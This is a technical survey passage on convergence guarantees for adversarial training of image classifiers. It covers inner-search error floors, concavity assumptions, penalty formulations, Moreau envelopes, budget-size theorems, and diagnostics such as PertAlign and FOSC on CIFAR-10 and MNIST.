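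Training can get stuck at this floor. For example, the loss ½θ² + 2θδ − ½δ² with |δ| ≤ 0.08 has the same constants. At θ = 0.04 the maximiser is δ* = 0.08. If the inner search returns δ̂ = −0.02, its first-order gap is exactly 0.01 and its distance from the maximiser is 0.1. The weight gradient at δ̂ is θ + 2δ̂ = 0, so the weights stop changing. The true gradient of the robust loss is θ + 2δ* = 0.2, and its square is 0.04. A better analysis therefore could not lower the floor without further assumptions about the inner search.

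To reduce the gradient norm to a target τ, the inner search needs η ≤ mτ²/L_θx², however long training runs. In the example, τ = 0.01 requires η ≤ 0.000025. Wang and colleagues tighten the inner search as training goes on, but their theorem uses a single η for all updates.

### Which constant is right?

The published constants differ. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues replace 1 + L_φ β with its largest possible value, 2, and prove a floor of 2L_θx²η/m, or 0.08 in the example. In their main-text theorem, they move the part that contains β into the shrinking term, which leaves a floor of L_θx²η/m, or 0.04. The shrinking term in that theorem is half as large as the steps of the proof give. Both results come from a corrected version of the paper. Later papers often repeat an older floor of 5L_θx²η/m, or 0.2.

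The factor of 5 also appears in the proof for *Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020), a method that saves computation by using fewer inner steps early in training. The coefficient on the inner error is (1 + 3L_φ β/2)/(1 − L_φ β/2), which equals 5 at the largest allowed learning rate, β = 1/L_φ, and approaches 1 as the learning rate falls. For long training runs, the smallest of the three constants therefore gives the exact floor, and the other two overestimate it. Relying on the factor of 5 would mean requiring an inner error five times smaller than necessary.

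Ye and colleagues express the inner error as a distance. If δ̂ is always within d of the maximiser, the gradient error is at most L_θx d and their floor is 5L_θx²d², which is again 0.2 when d = 0.1. This floor does not depend on the concavity constant m, though m still affects the shrinking term through L_φ. Halving d divides this floor by four, whereas halving η only halves the other floor. However, nobody can measure the distance to an unknown maximiser, while computing the first-order gap takes only one input gradient. Ye and colleagues describe d in the main text as the distance from the original image, but their proof in the appendix uses the distance to the maximiser.

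In *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) work out the inner error for YOPO ("you only propagate once"), a training method that takes several ascent steps for each full backward pass, recomputing only the first layer's part of the gradient at each step. One part of the error is multiplied by 1 − m/L_xx at each step, so if m/L_xx = 0.1, about 44 steps reduce it a hundredfold. Another part grows as (n − 1)², where n is the number of steps per full pass, so too many steps per pass can make the result worse. The floor in the convergence bound is 5L_θx²/m times this error. But the error is a bound on the squared input gradient, so strong concavity gives m² in the denominator rather than m. The argument also works only if the maximiser lies inside the budget, where the input gradient vanishes.

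Two later papers adapt the theorem to other forms of adversarial training. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to training in which a second network chooses the attack's settings, and assumes strong concavity in that network's weights. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) obtains the same 1/√T rate for training spread over many machines.

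### Is a network's loss strongly concave?

The theorem needs a single constant m > 0 that holds for every training image and for all weights reached during training. No such constant exists for a ReLU classifier with cross-entropy loss, because the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input has no negative eigenvalues away from the kinks. Strong concavity therefore fails on even the smallest ball. Wang and colleagues rely on the near-smoothness of very wide networks, but this does not make the loss concave.

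A smooth network can have negative curvature, but strong concavity over the whole budget conflicts with the purpose of training, which is to make the robust loss small. By the second inequality above, the loss at any allowed perturbation is at least (m/2)d² below the maximum, where d is its distance from δ*. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the maximum is at least (m/2)d² for the allowed perturbation farthest from δ*. In the standard ℓ∞ box for CIFAR-10, some corner is at least 1.74 from δ*, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The robust loss is therefore at least 1.51m on every picture.

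With m = 1, as in the example, every picture would have a robust loss of at least 1.51, when guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.30. If training reduces a picture's robust loss to 0.1, then m is at most 0.066 on that picture, which raises the example's floor from 0.04 to at least 0.6. Successful training thus drives m towards zero and makes the guarantee meaningless. A smaller budget allows a larger m at the same robust loss. For the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the minimum robust loss is 0.125m, so a robust loss of 0.1 allows an m of up to 0.8.

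The many separate maxima in Mądry and colleagues' experiments also contradict the assumption, since a strongly concave loss has only one.

Wang and colleagues, Seidman and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all justify the assumption by citing the analysis of Sinha and colleagues. That analysis makes the inner problem strongly concave by changing it, so it does not apply to the original loss over a fixed ball.

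### Replacing the budget with a penalty

Sinha and colleagues let the attacker choose a perturbation of any size, at a price. In the simplest case, the inner problem becomes

φ_γ(θ) = max over all δ of [ ℓ(θ, x + δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖₂² ].

The penalty subtracts γ from every eigenvalue of the Hessian, as λ did for a quadratic in a ball. No eigenvalue of the original Hessian exceeds L_xx, so if γ > L_xx the penalised problem is strongly concave with m = γ − L_xx. It then has one maximiser, Danskin's theorem applies, and gradient ascent converges to that maximiser from any starting point.

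With steps of 1/γ times the slope, the ascent is simply

δ ← ∇ₓℓ(θ, x + δ)/γ,

and each step reduces the distance to the maximiser by a factor of at least γ/L_xx.

The penalty also limits the size of the perturbations. At the maximiser, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the penalty, so ∇ₓℓ(θ, x + δ*) = γδ*. If the norm of the loss gradient never exceeds G, every worst-case perturbation has length at most G/γ, which is less than G/L_xx.

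The earlier loss δ₁ + 10δ₂², with L_xx = 20, shows how tight this limit can be. For any γ above 20, the penalised maximiser is (1/γ, 0), which is less than 0.05 from the origin. The penalty therefore makes the problem concave only at distances where the linear method already finds the true maximiser. It can do more for other losses, such as the earlier two-dimensional quadratic with curvature 200, where γ ≈ 230 gives exactly the maximiser on the disc of radius 0.1, which the linear method misses.

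A solution of the penalised problem also gives a guarantee for a fixed ℓ2 budget. Within a ball of radius ε the penalty is at most γε²/2, so

φ(θ) ≤ φ_γ(θ) + γε²/2.

In the same example with γ = 25, φ_γ is 0.02. For ε = 0.04 the bound is 0.04, which equals the true maximum. For ε = 0.2 the bound is 0.52, compared with a true maximum of 0.425. The inequality holds for every budget but is tightest when ε equals the length of the penalised maximiser.

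### How the penalty affects the floor

Sinha and colleagues' convergence theorem has the same shape as the one above. The average squared gradient of the penalised objective is at most

σ√(8L_φ Δ/T) + 2L_θx²η/(γ − L_xx),

with L_φ = L_θθ + L_θx²/(γ − L_xx). Here η is the value gap of the penalised problem, and the 2 comes from the weaker distance bound √(2η/m). The theorem guarantees progress on φ_γ, so its conclusion reaches the original robust loss only through the upper bound above.

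Increasing γ makes the inner problem easier to solve but weakens the attack. The table uses L_xx = 20, L_θx = 2 and η = 0.01, and assumes that the slope of the loss is at most 1.

| γ | m | Steps that make the distance to the maximiser ten times smaller | Floor | Limit on the length of δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.048 |
| 40 | 20 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| 200 | 180 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |

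In practice, Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the Hessian at each training example instead of calculating L_xx for all inputs and weights, which verifies the condition only approximately. On MNIST, they used the penalty γ‖δ‖₂², without the factor of ½, and set γ to 0.04 times the average length of an image, or about 0.37. The penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. With half that γ, which allows a larger attack, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the data. They acknowledge that their method then becomes a heuristic like PGD training.

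At the smaller attack size, the method kept at least 99% accuracy on clean test digits and was more robust to PGD attacks than the networks trained with FGSM and PGD. At the larger size, it still did better against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, which is about as long as other adversarial methods take.

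This fix also depends on the Euclidean norm. A penalty on the squared ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of δ. If one entry is 0.03 and all the others are smaller, changing the others slightly leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty adds no negative curvature in those directions. The penalised loss can therefore remain convex in those directions however large γ is. For ℓ∞ attacks, Sinha and colleagues offer an algorithm without a convergence guarantee.

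## How small the budget must be without concavity

Without concavity, a picture can have several worst-case perturbations with the same loss. At weights where this happens, the robust loss φ can have a kink, where its gradient is undefined, so a bound on ‖∇φ‖ no longer makes sense everywhere. The value gap is still defined at these weights, and the Taylor remainder bounds it whether or not the loss is concave. We can therefore still work out how small the budget must be for training on an approximation to succeed.

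### Ties between worst-case perturbations

Danskin's theorem has a general form that covers ties. As Deng and colleagues state it, the slope of φ in a direction r is

max over all worst-case perturbations δ* of r·∇θℓ(θ, δ*).

In the earlier example θ₂ + 2θ₁δ, the step that raised the robust loss had direction r = (−2, −1). The weight gradient at θ₁ = 0 is (2δ, 1), so r·∇θℓ = −4δ − 1. This is −5 at δ = 1 but +3 at δ = −1, and the theorem takes the larger value. Mądry and colleagues' corollary in effect used only the −5. The counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* also holds at any learning rate. The direction of steepest descent is opposite the shortest weighted average of the gradients at all the maximisers. Here that average is (0, 1), so the step leaves θ₁ unchanged.

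An exact tie between two peaks is very unlikely at randomly chosen weights, but training tends to produce ties because lowering the higher peak often raises the other until they are level. For example, if the loss is θδ with |δ| ≤ 1, the robust loss is |θ|, and its minimum is at θ = 0, where the tie occurs. But a tie on one picture affects only 1/128 of the average gradient in a batch of 128, so it is unclear how much ties disturb real training.

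*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* also proposes a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), based on the correct theorem. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common rescaling of each layer's outputs). PGD training still did better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and the paper offers no theoretical explanation for this. Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to ReLU networks because, as Cevher (2024) notes in *Mathematics of Data*, their loss is not continuously differentiable.

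Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested DDi on text classifiers. On sentences from film reviews, it raised accuracy under a word-substitution attack from 20% to 61%. But adding only DDi's gradient-normalisation step to ordinary training gave 53%, and rescaling an ordinary model's outputs to make it overconfident gave 59%. The overconfident models gave their chosen class nearly 100% probability whatever the input, so the attack had almost no signal to follow. Recalibration removed most of the apparent robustness.

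### Stationary pairs and stationary weights

Ties also affect what training should aim for. In the earlier example θδ − δ³/3 with −2 ≤ δ ≤ 2, a gradient method that starts at the equilibrium (0, 0) never moves. But δ = 0 is not even a local maximum, since the loss at θ = 0 rises as δ falls.

The robust loss is 8/3 − 2θ for θ ≤ 1, where the maximiser is δ = −2, and (2/3)θ^(3/2) for θ between 1 and 4, where the maximiser is δ = √θ. The two pieces meet at the minimum, θ = 1, where both equal 2/3. Both δ = −2 and δ = 1 are maximisers there, although Ostrovskii and colleagues call (1, −2) the unique solution. The weight gradient equals δ, so it is not zero at either maximiser, but one third of −2 plus two thirds of 1 is zero. A search for pairs with vanishing gradients would therefore reject the best weights and accept θ = 0, so Ostrovskii and colleagues look for stationary points of φ itself.

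### Weak convexity and the Moreau envelope

A function is weakly convex with constant L if adding (L/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex. The robust loss φ is always weakly convex with constant L_θθ. For a fixed δ, no eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian in the weights is below −L_θθ, so ℓ(θ, δ) + (L_θθ/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so taking the maximum over δ preserves convexity however the loss behaves in δ. Any kink in φ therefore points downward, like the kink in |θ|.

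A vector v is a subgradient of φ at θ if, for all other weights θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(θ′ − θ) − (L_θθ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The weight gradient at every worst-case perturbation is a subgradient, and so is any weighted average of these gradients. The weights are stationary when zero is a subgradient.

The length of a subgradient is a poor measure of progress, however. The slope of |θ| is 1 at θ = 0.0001, just as it is far from the minimum. The Moreau envelope fixes this by smoothing the kink:

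φ_env(θ) = min over u of [ φ(u) + L_θθ‖u − θ‖² ].

The expression in brackets is strongly convex in u, so it has a single minimiser θ⁺, and the envelope has gradient 2L_θθ(θ − θ⁺). If this gradient has length at most τ, then θ⁺ is within τ/(2L_θθ) of θ, and φ has a subgradient of length at most τ at θ⁺. For φ = |θ| and L_θθ = 1, the envelope is θ² when |θ| ≤ ½ and |θ| − ¼ farther out. Its gradient at θ = 0.01 is 0.02, which is small, as it should be this close to the minimum.

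### What a value gap costs

Suppose the inner search returns a perturbation δ̂ with value gap η, and let ĝ be the weight gradient there. Because δ̂ is also allowed at any other weights θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ ℓ(θ′, δ̂) ≥ φ(θ) − η + ĝ·(θ′ − θ) − (L_θθ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

This is the subgradient inequality with a slack of η. It requires no concavity, and δ̂ can be arbitrarily far from every maximiser.

The inequality also explains why the wrong-signed gradient in the earlier example, 1 + θδ, does limited harm. A perturbation with the wrong sign has a value gap of 2|θ|, which is small only when θ is close to the kink at zero. At θ = 0.01 the step goes in the wrong direction, but the weights are already nearly stationary as measured by the envelope.

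To bound the progress of training, set θ′ = θ⁺ in the inequality and use the strong convexity of the function that θ⁺ minimises. This gives

ĝ·(θ − θ⁺) ≥ L_θθ‖θ − θ⁺‖² − η.

Unless η is too large, a step against ĝ therefore moves towards θ⁺. If the mean squared length of ĝ is at most G², an update with learning rate β lowers the envelope, on average, by at least

(β/2)‖∇φ_env‖² − 2L_θθ βη − L_θθ β²G².

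Let Δ be the initial value of the envelope minus its minimum. Adding up T updates bounds the average of ‖∇φ_env‖² by

2Δ/(βT) + 2L_θθ βG² + 4L_θθ η.

With the best β, the first two terms add up to 4G√(L_θθ Δ/T), which vanishes as T grows, leaving a floor of 4L_θθ η. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) prove a bound with this floor in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*. For training on many pictures, η is the average value gap.

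Training can stall exactly at the floor. One example is the loss −θ²/2 + δ(0.01 − 0.1θ), with δ between 0 and 1 and θ between −0.5 and 0.5, for which L_θθ = 1. At θ = 0 the maximiser is δ = 1. If the inner search returns δ̂ = 0 instead, the value gap η is 0.01 and the weight gradient is zero, so the weights never change. The envelope's minimiser is θ⁺ = 0.1, so the squared gradient of the envelope is 0.04, which equals 4L_θθ η.

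Under strong concavity the floor was L_θx²η/m, which was also 0.04 with the constants in that example (L_θx = 2, m = 1, η = 0.01). The new floor does not grow as m approaches zero, so successful training no longer makes the guarantee useless. However, the guarantee now covers only the envelope, so it applies only to weights near those that training has reached.

Reaching τ = 0.1 with L_θθ = 1 requires η below τ²/4 = 0.0025. With η at half that value, G = 1 and Δ = 2, the bound gives 1.28 million updates. A target ten times smaller needs 10,000 times as many, because T grows as τ⁻⁴. Ostrovskii and colleagues give this rate for methods that can maximise the inner problem without concavity. The best known methods need on the order of τ⁻³ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, if the inner problem is concave, and τ⁻² if it is strongly concave.

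The Taylor remainder now brings in the budget. Maximising an approximation of order k leaves a value gap of at most 2ρ_k Dᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!. The floor stays below τ² if

8L_θθ ρ_k Dᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)! ≤ τ².

The allowed diameter is therefore proportional to τ for a linear approximation and to τ^(2/3) for a quadratic one.

### The small-domain theorem

The calculation above uses the approximation only to choose δ̂ and then differentiates the true loss. The main theorem of Ostrovskii and colleagues covers the alternative of training entirely on the approximation. Let φ̂ be the maximum of the order-k Taylor approximation over the budget, and suppose that training has brought the gradient of φ̂'s envelope down to τ/6. The theorem guarantees that the gradient of φ's envelope is then at most τ, provided at least one of two conditions holds:

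- **Value condition:** L_θθ ρ_k Dᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)! ≤ (25/288)τ².
- **Coupling condition:** L̄_θx D ≤ τ/24.

For k ≥ 1, both envelopes and the value condition strictly require a slightly larger constant than L_θθ, because a Taylor approximation can curve more sharply in the weights than the loss does. The correction shrinks as D shrinks. The constant L̄_θx is L_θx for k = 0 and 3L_θx for k = 1. For k = 2 it is L_θx plus D times the rate at which the input Hessian changes with the weights.

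The value condition comes from comparing two minimisers. Let E be the remainder bound, ρ_k Dᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!. The functions φ and φ̂ differ by at most E at every θ. Adding the same penalty L_θθ‖u − θ‖² to each makes both strongly convex with constant L_θθ. If their minimisers are a distance d apart, strong convexity gives L_θθ d² ≤ 2E, so the envelope gradients differ by at most 2L_θθ d ≤ √(8L_θθ E). Under the value condition this is at most 5τ/6, and adding the τ/6 from training gives a total of at most τ.

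The coupling condition doesn't depend on the approximation being accurate. Within the budget, the weight gradient of the loss varies by at most L_θx D. If that is much smaller than τ, any allowed perturbation gives nearly the right gradient, including no perturbation. For k = 0 the surrogate problem is ordinary training on clean images, and the theorem then guarantees that its stationary weights are also nearly stationary for the robust loss.

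The table gives the largest allowed diameter when L_θθ, L_θx and ρ_k all equal 1, without the correction to L_θθ. It uses the coupling condition for order zero and the value condition for the other orders.

| Target τ | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0042 | 0.042 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.00042 | 0.0042 | 0.037 |
| 0.001 | 0.000042 | 0.00042 | 0.0080 |

Moving from order zero to order one increases the allowed diameter D by only a constant factor. At order one, the value condition allows D up to 5τ/(12√(L_θθ L_xx)), and the coupling condition allows D up to τ/(72L_θx). The coupling condition therefore allows a larger diameter only if L_θx is below a thirtieth of √(L_θθ L_xx). At order two the advantage grows as τ shrinks, and for small enough τ the allowed diameter no longer depends on L_θx. If the constants stayed fixed as the order k increased, an order of about 2 log(1/τ)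 − 1 would allow a diameter that doesn't shrink with τ. But maximising the approximation is already intractable at order three.

If the Taylor expansion starts at the clean picture, which is in the middle of the budget, the same proof works with D/2 in place of D in the value condition. This doubles the allowed diameters to 0.083 and 0.35 for τ = 0.1.

### Losses for which a larger budget fails

Ostrovskii and colleagues show that no proof could relax these conditions by much. Most of their counterexamples have the form −L_θθ θ²/2 + L_θx θδ ± ρ_k|δ|ᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!, with one weight and one input value. One of this kind for the linear approximation is

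−θ²/2 + θδ + δ²/2 with |δ| ≤ D/2.

Here L_θθ, L_θx and L_xx are all 1. The robust loss is −θ²/2 + |θ|D/2 + D²/8, which has a local minimum at θ = 0. If the linear expansion starts at δ = −D/4 instead, the maximum of the approximation has a kink and a local minimum at θ = D/4. Training on the approximation could settle there with a measured gradient of zero. The gradient of the true envelope at θ = D/4 is D/2, so this point meets the target τ = 0.1 only if D is at most 0.2. The theorem guarantees success for D up to 0.042, about a fifth of that limit.

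Expanding around the midpoint removes the error in this example, but not in general. For the loss −θ²/2 + θδ/2 − δ²/2, the surrogate built around δ = 0 is stationary at θ = D/4, where the gradient of the true envelope is −0.3D. Training would be unlikely to stay at that point, because it is a local maximum of the surrogate, but the theorem has to cover every stationary point. This loss is also strongly concave in δ, so concavity alone does not make a linear approximation safe.

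For general k, the counterexamples have a true envelope gradient of at least a constant times

(1/(k + 1)) · min{ L_θx D, √(L_θθ ρ_k Dᵏ⁺¹/k!) }.

This matches the theorem up to a factor that grows with k. Ostrovskii and colleagues conjecture that the factor is unnecessary, but it hardly matters for the orders at which one can maximise the Taylor expansion efficiently.

### Algorithms and their costs

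For each tractable order, Ostrovskii and colleagues give an algorithm and count its steps. The examples in the table set all constants to 1, the starting gap Δ to 2 and τ to 0.1.

| Order | Perturbation used | Largest diameter | Weight updates | Total work grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (a fixed centre) | 0.0042 | 60,000 | τ⁻² |
| 1 | One linear step | 0.0005 | 560,000 | τ⁻² |
| 2 | Krylov search in a Euclidean ball | 0.17 | About 500 billion | τ^(−13/3) |

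These counts are upper bounds with generous constants, and practical training might need far fewer updates. The order-two count gives only about a 50% chance of success. At order two, the number of updates grows as τ⁻⁴ and the number of Hessian-vector products per update grows as τ^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. A target ten times smaller needs more than 20,000 times the work at order two, compared with 100 times at orders zero and one.

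The order-one algorithm has a stricter requirement than the approximation theorem:

200 · min{ L_θx, √(L_θθ L_xx) } · D ≤ τ.

When L_θx is the smaller of the two constants, the algorithm maximises the linear approximation at the centre and differentiates the true loss at the resulting point. With an ℓ∞ budget, this is FGSM training on the full dataset. Its guarantee requires D ≤ τ/(200L_θx), whereas ordinary training on clean images has the same guarantee up to D = τ/(24L_θx). The guarantee therefore holds for training without any attack whenever it holds for FGSM training, and it allows a diameter about eight times as large.

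When L_θx is larger, the algorithm takes a single ascent step of 1/L_xx times the gradient, projects the result into the budget and differentiates the approximation itself, which requires mixed derivatives. Only this version can have a guarantee for budgets too large for ordinary training, and only if L_θx exceeds about 8√(L_θθ L_xx).

### How flat a CIFAR-10 loss would have to be

The standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 has a diameter of 3.48, about 83 times the 0.042 that the theorem allows at order one and 20 times the 0.17 at order two. Smaller smoothness constants would close the gap. For τ = 0.1, the value condition requires:

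| Budget | Diameter | L_θθ L_xx at most (order 1) | L_θθ ρ₂ at most (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3.48 | 0.00014 | 0.00012 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0052 |

Expanding around the clean picture makes these limits four times larger at order one and eight times larger at order two. With L_θθ = 1, L_xx could then be at most 0.00057 for the ℓ∞ budget.

The experiments of Sinha and colleagues imply that the loss of their smooth MNIST network had an upward curvature of at least about 0.37 on more than a tenth of the training digits. With L_xx = 0.37 and L_θθ = 1, the theorem would allow a Euclidean radius of about 0.07, whereas the average digit has a Euclidean norm of about 9.

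One can also state the value condition as a limit on the Taylor error itself, without L_xx or D. The approximation must match the loss to within 0.087τ²/L_θθ everywhere in the budget. For τ = 0.1 and L_θθ = 1 this is 0.00087, compared with a loss of 2.30 for uniform guessing. Loosening the target to τ = 1 raises the limit to 0.087. This form is less pessimistic than the one with L_xx because it uses the actual error instead of the remainder bound.

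### Averaging over many pictures

Adversarial training averages φ over n pictures, each with its own perturbation. Liang and colleagues point out that this average equals a single maximisation over all n perturbations together. The set of joint perturbations has diameter √n D, or about 778 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures at the standard budget. This at first seems too large for the theorem to be useful.

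However, averaging also divides each picture's contribution to the loss by n. The gradient with respect to the joint perturbation therefore has the smoothness constant L_xx/n, and the order-one value condition contains

L_θθ · (L_xx/n) · (√n D)² = L_θθ L_xx D².

The number of pictures cancels, so the condition on each picture's diameter stays the same. It also cancels in the coupling condition for order one, where L_θx becomes L_θx/√n.

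Applying the theorem in the same way at order two gives L_θθ ρ₂ √n D³, which would make the allowed diameter about six times smaller for 50,000 pictures. The factor √n comes only from treating the perturbations as one long vector. The proof of the value condition requires only that the average approximation be within E of the average loss, which is true whenever each picture's approximation is within E of its loss. The per-picture condition therefore holds at every order.

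### Guarantees of other kinds

Some convergence results avoid the inner error by changing what they guarantee. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) shows that training sufficiently wide networks achieves a low loss under the attack used in training. This does not bound the value gap. If the attack always returned the clean picture, the same kind of guarantee would hold for ordinary training and imply no robustness.

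For two-layer networks of any width and with any initial weights, PGD provably finds nearly worst-case perturbations if it climbs a reflected loss. In terms of the margin z, the usual logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the reflected one is −log(1 + eᶻ). Both rise as the margin falls, so they have the same worst-case perturbations. But when the margin is large, the usual loss is nearly flat while the reflected one is still steep, so the attack keeps moving. The accompanying guarantee for the whole of training assumes linearly separable data, and CIFAR-10 is far from linearly separable.

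A cruder bound uses only the size of the budget. No allowed perturbation is farther than D from a worst-case one, so the gradient error is at most L_θx D, and the floor on the squared envelope gradient is at most 4L_θx²D². The method of Cao and colleagues, which trains many connected agents together, uses subgradients at the worst-case perturbation, or at an FGSM or PGD perturbation when no formula for the worst case exists. The crude bound covers this substitution however poor the attack is, but it does not become tighter when the attack is good.

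Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, spread many Taylor approximations over the budget instead of relying on one. They sample perturbations δ₁, …, δ_N and give each one the score

ℓ(θ, δⱼ) + max over allowed z of [ ∇ₓℓ(θ, δⱼ)·(z − δⱼ) − (L̂/2)‖z − δⱼ‖² ],

where L̂ is larger than L_xx. The second term is an increase in loss that one projected gradient step from δⱼ is certain to achieve, because the loss cannot bend downward faster than the penalty does. The highest score is therefore a lower bound on φ. If every allowed perturbation lies within a distance s of some sample, this bound falls short of φ by at most L̂s². Taking the highest loss among the samples, without the gradient term, gives an error proportional to s instead.

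In high dimensions, s shrinks very slowly as samples are added. For the standard CIFAR-10 budget, a single sample at the clean picture gives s = 1.74, and the error bound is then essentially the order-one bound on the value gap. Halving s with a regular grid requires two positions per colour value, or 2³⁰⁷² samples.

Luo and colleagues bound the value without assuming concavity. But to bound the distance between their subgradients and those of φ, they assume that the squared norm of the input gradient is at least a positive constant times the value gap. At the edge of the budget, this uses only the part of the gradient that an allowed step can follow. This Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition rules out suboptimal local maxima, which are the main obstacle for attacks on real networks.

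Their experiments use perturbations with two to five dimensions. In a two-dimensional test problem, the error in the optimal value shrank roughly as s^2.01 with the gradient term and s^1.24 without it, close to the predicted powers. They also trained logistic regression on two medical datasets, where a single perturbation rescaled five groups of features for all patients. Compared with plain sampling, the method lowered the robust test loss by 0.4% to 17.2% on breast-tumour data and by 16.3% to 31.3% on voice recordings used to detect Parkinson's disease.

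## Measuring the inner error on a trained network

The conditions on the budget depend on constants such as L_θθ and ρ_k, which are rarely known for a real network and may not exist for one with ReLUs. But one can measure how the loss behaves around particular pictures at the current weights. The fastest measurements reuse gradients that training already computes, while the slowest take minutes per picture.

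### Comparing input gradients

A single linear step finds the worst-case perturbation if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the budget, so a natural first check is whether the gradient has changed direction by the end of the step. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) defines PertAlign as the cosine of the angle between the gradient at a random starting point in the budget and the gradient after the step. It is 1 if the direction has not changed and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular.

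To see how PertAlign depends on curvature, let g be the gradient before a step αv, and H the Hessian there. The gradient after the step is approximately g + αHv. The part of αHv along g changes only the gradient's length, provided it does not reverse it. The perpendicular part, α(Hv)⊥, turns the gradient by an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖. Since the cosine of a small angle ω is about 1 − ω²/2,

1 − PertAlign ≈ α²‖(Hv)⊥‖² / (2‖g‖²).

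In the earlier quadratic, g = (3, −4) and the curvature in the first direction is 200. For an ℓ2 step of length 0.01 along the gradient, the formula gives a PertAlign of 0.982, and the exact cosine is 0.986. For a step of length 0.1, the formula gives −0.84, but the exact cosine is 0.79. PertAlign therefore estimates curvature poorly over long steps, though it still shows that the gradient has turned.

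PertAlign needs almost no extra computation. The attack already computes the first gradient, and the weight update then runs a backward pass at the perturbed image. Extending that pass by one layer, to the input, gives the second gradient.

In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775. The accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated at about batch 3,825, as the network underwent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. With batches of 128, the 50 batches between them are about an eighth of a pass through the training set. That is enough time for a program to react, but the timing comes from a single run. Two other signals, the share of perturbations that lower the loss and the divergence between clean and perturbed predictions, changed only after the accuracies had separated.

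PertAlign can also be 1 when the step is poor. For the earlier loss δ₁ + 10δ₂² on a disc of radius 0.2, a linear step from the clean input goes to (0.2, 0). The gradient is (1, 0) at both ends, so PertAlign is 1, yet the value gap is 0.225. The loss curves upward at right angles to the step, but this curvature doesn't affect the gradient at either end.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) instead compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point in the ℓ∞ box. This measure, gradient alignment, needs one more input gradient than FGSM. In the example, it averages 0.52 when δ₂ is drawn uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2, so it detects the curvature that PertAlign misses.

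But random points are a weak test in high dimensions. Suppose a CIFAR-10 loss curves along a single direction whose 3,072 entries all have the same magnitude. At the standard budget of 8/255, an attacker can move 1.74 along that direction, while a uniformly random perturbation typically moves only 0.018, or 1/96 as far. Teymourian and colleagues find that gradient alignment is often higher than PertAlign, which they attribute to greater curvature along adversarial directions. In their FGSM run, both measures began to fall at about the same batch.

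Neither cosine has a universal threshold. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of about 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. During FGSM training, it fell from 0.95 shortly before catastrophic overfitting to 0.05 within an epoch. In FGSM training on ImageNet with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, it declined gradually and catastrophic overfitting did not follow. A sudden drop is therefore a better sign of catastrophic overfitting than a low value.

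### The first-order stationary condition

The first-order gap from the convergence bounds, or FOSC (first-order stationary condition), tests the perturbation itself. With g now the input gradient at x + δ̂, it equals the maximum of g·δ over the budget, minus g·δ̂. For an ℓ∞ budget the dual norm gives that maximum, so

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − g·δ̂ = Σⱼ (ε|gⱼ| − gⱼδ̂ⱼ).

No term in the sum is negative. A term is zero if the slope gⱼ is zero or if δ̂ⱼ has reached the end of its interval in the uphill direction.

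If the budget ε is 0.1, the perturbation δ̂ is (0.1, −0.05) and the gradient g at δ̂ is (2, −3), then ε‖g‖₁ is 0.5 and g·δ̂ is 0.35, so FOSC is 0.15. The first entry of δ̂ contributes nothing because it is already at its limit. The second contributes all 0.15 because it can still move by −0.05 along a slope of −3.

The formula does not account for the limits on pixel values. If a colour value is already 0 and the gradient points towards a lower value, the formula counts a gain that no valid picture can achieve. Using the range each value can actually take corrects this. FOSC needs only the input gradient at x + δ̂, which the extended backward pass for PertAlign already computes.

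Wang and colleagues tested how FOSC relates to the strength of an attack. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, attacked the test images in the same way and sorted the results into 20 groups with FOSC values from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy fell and average loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC approached zero. They also followed 20 individual images through the attack and found that FOSC fell consistently towards zero, while the loss levelled off at very different values. FOSC is therefore easier to compare between images than the loss, whose maximum is unknown and varies from image to image.

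When Wang and colleagues varied PGD's step size, the final loss distributions were almost identical, but the most robust networks had FOSC values more concentrated near zero. Late in ordinary PGD-10 training, less than 30% of the perturbations had a FOSC between 0 and 0.1, so the value of 0.01 in the earlier convergence example was optimistic for most pictures.

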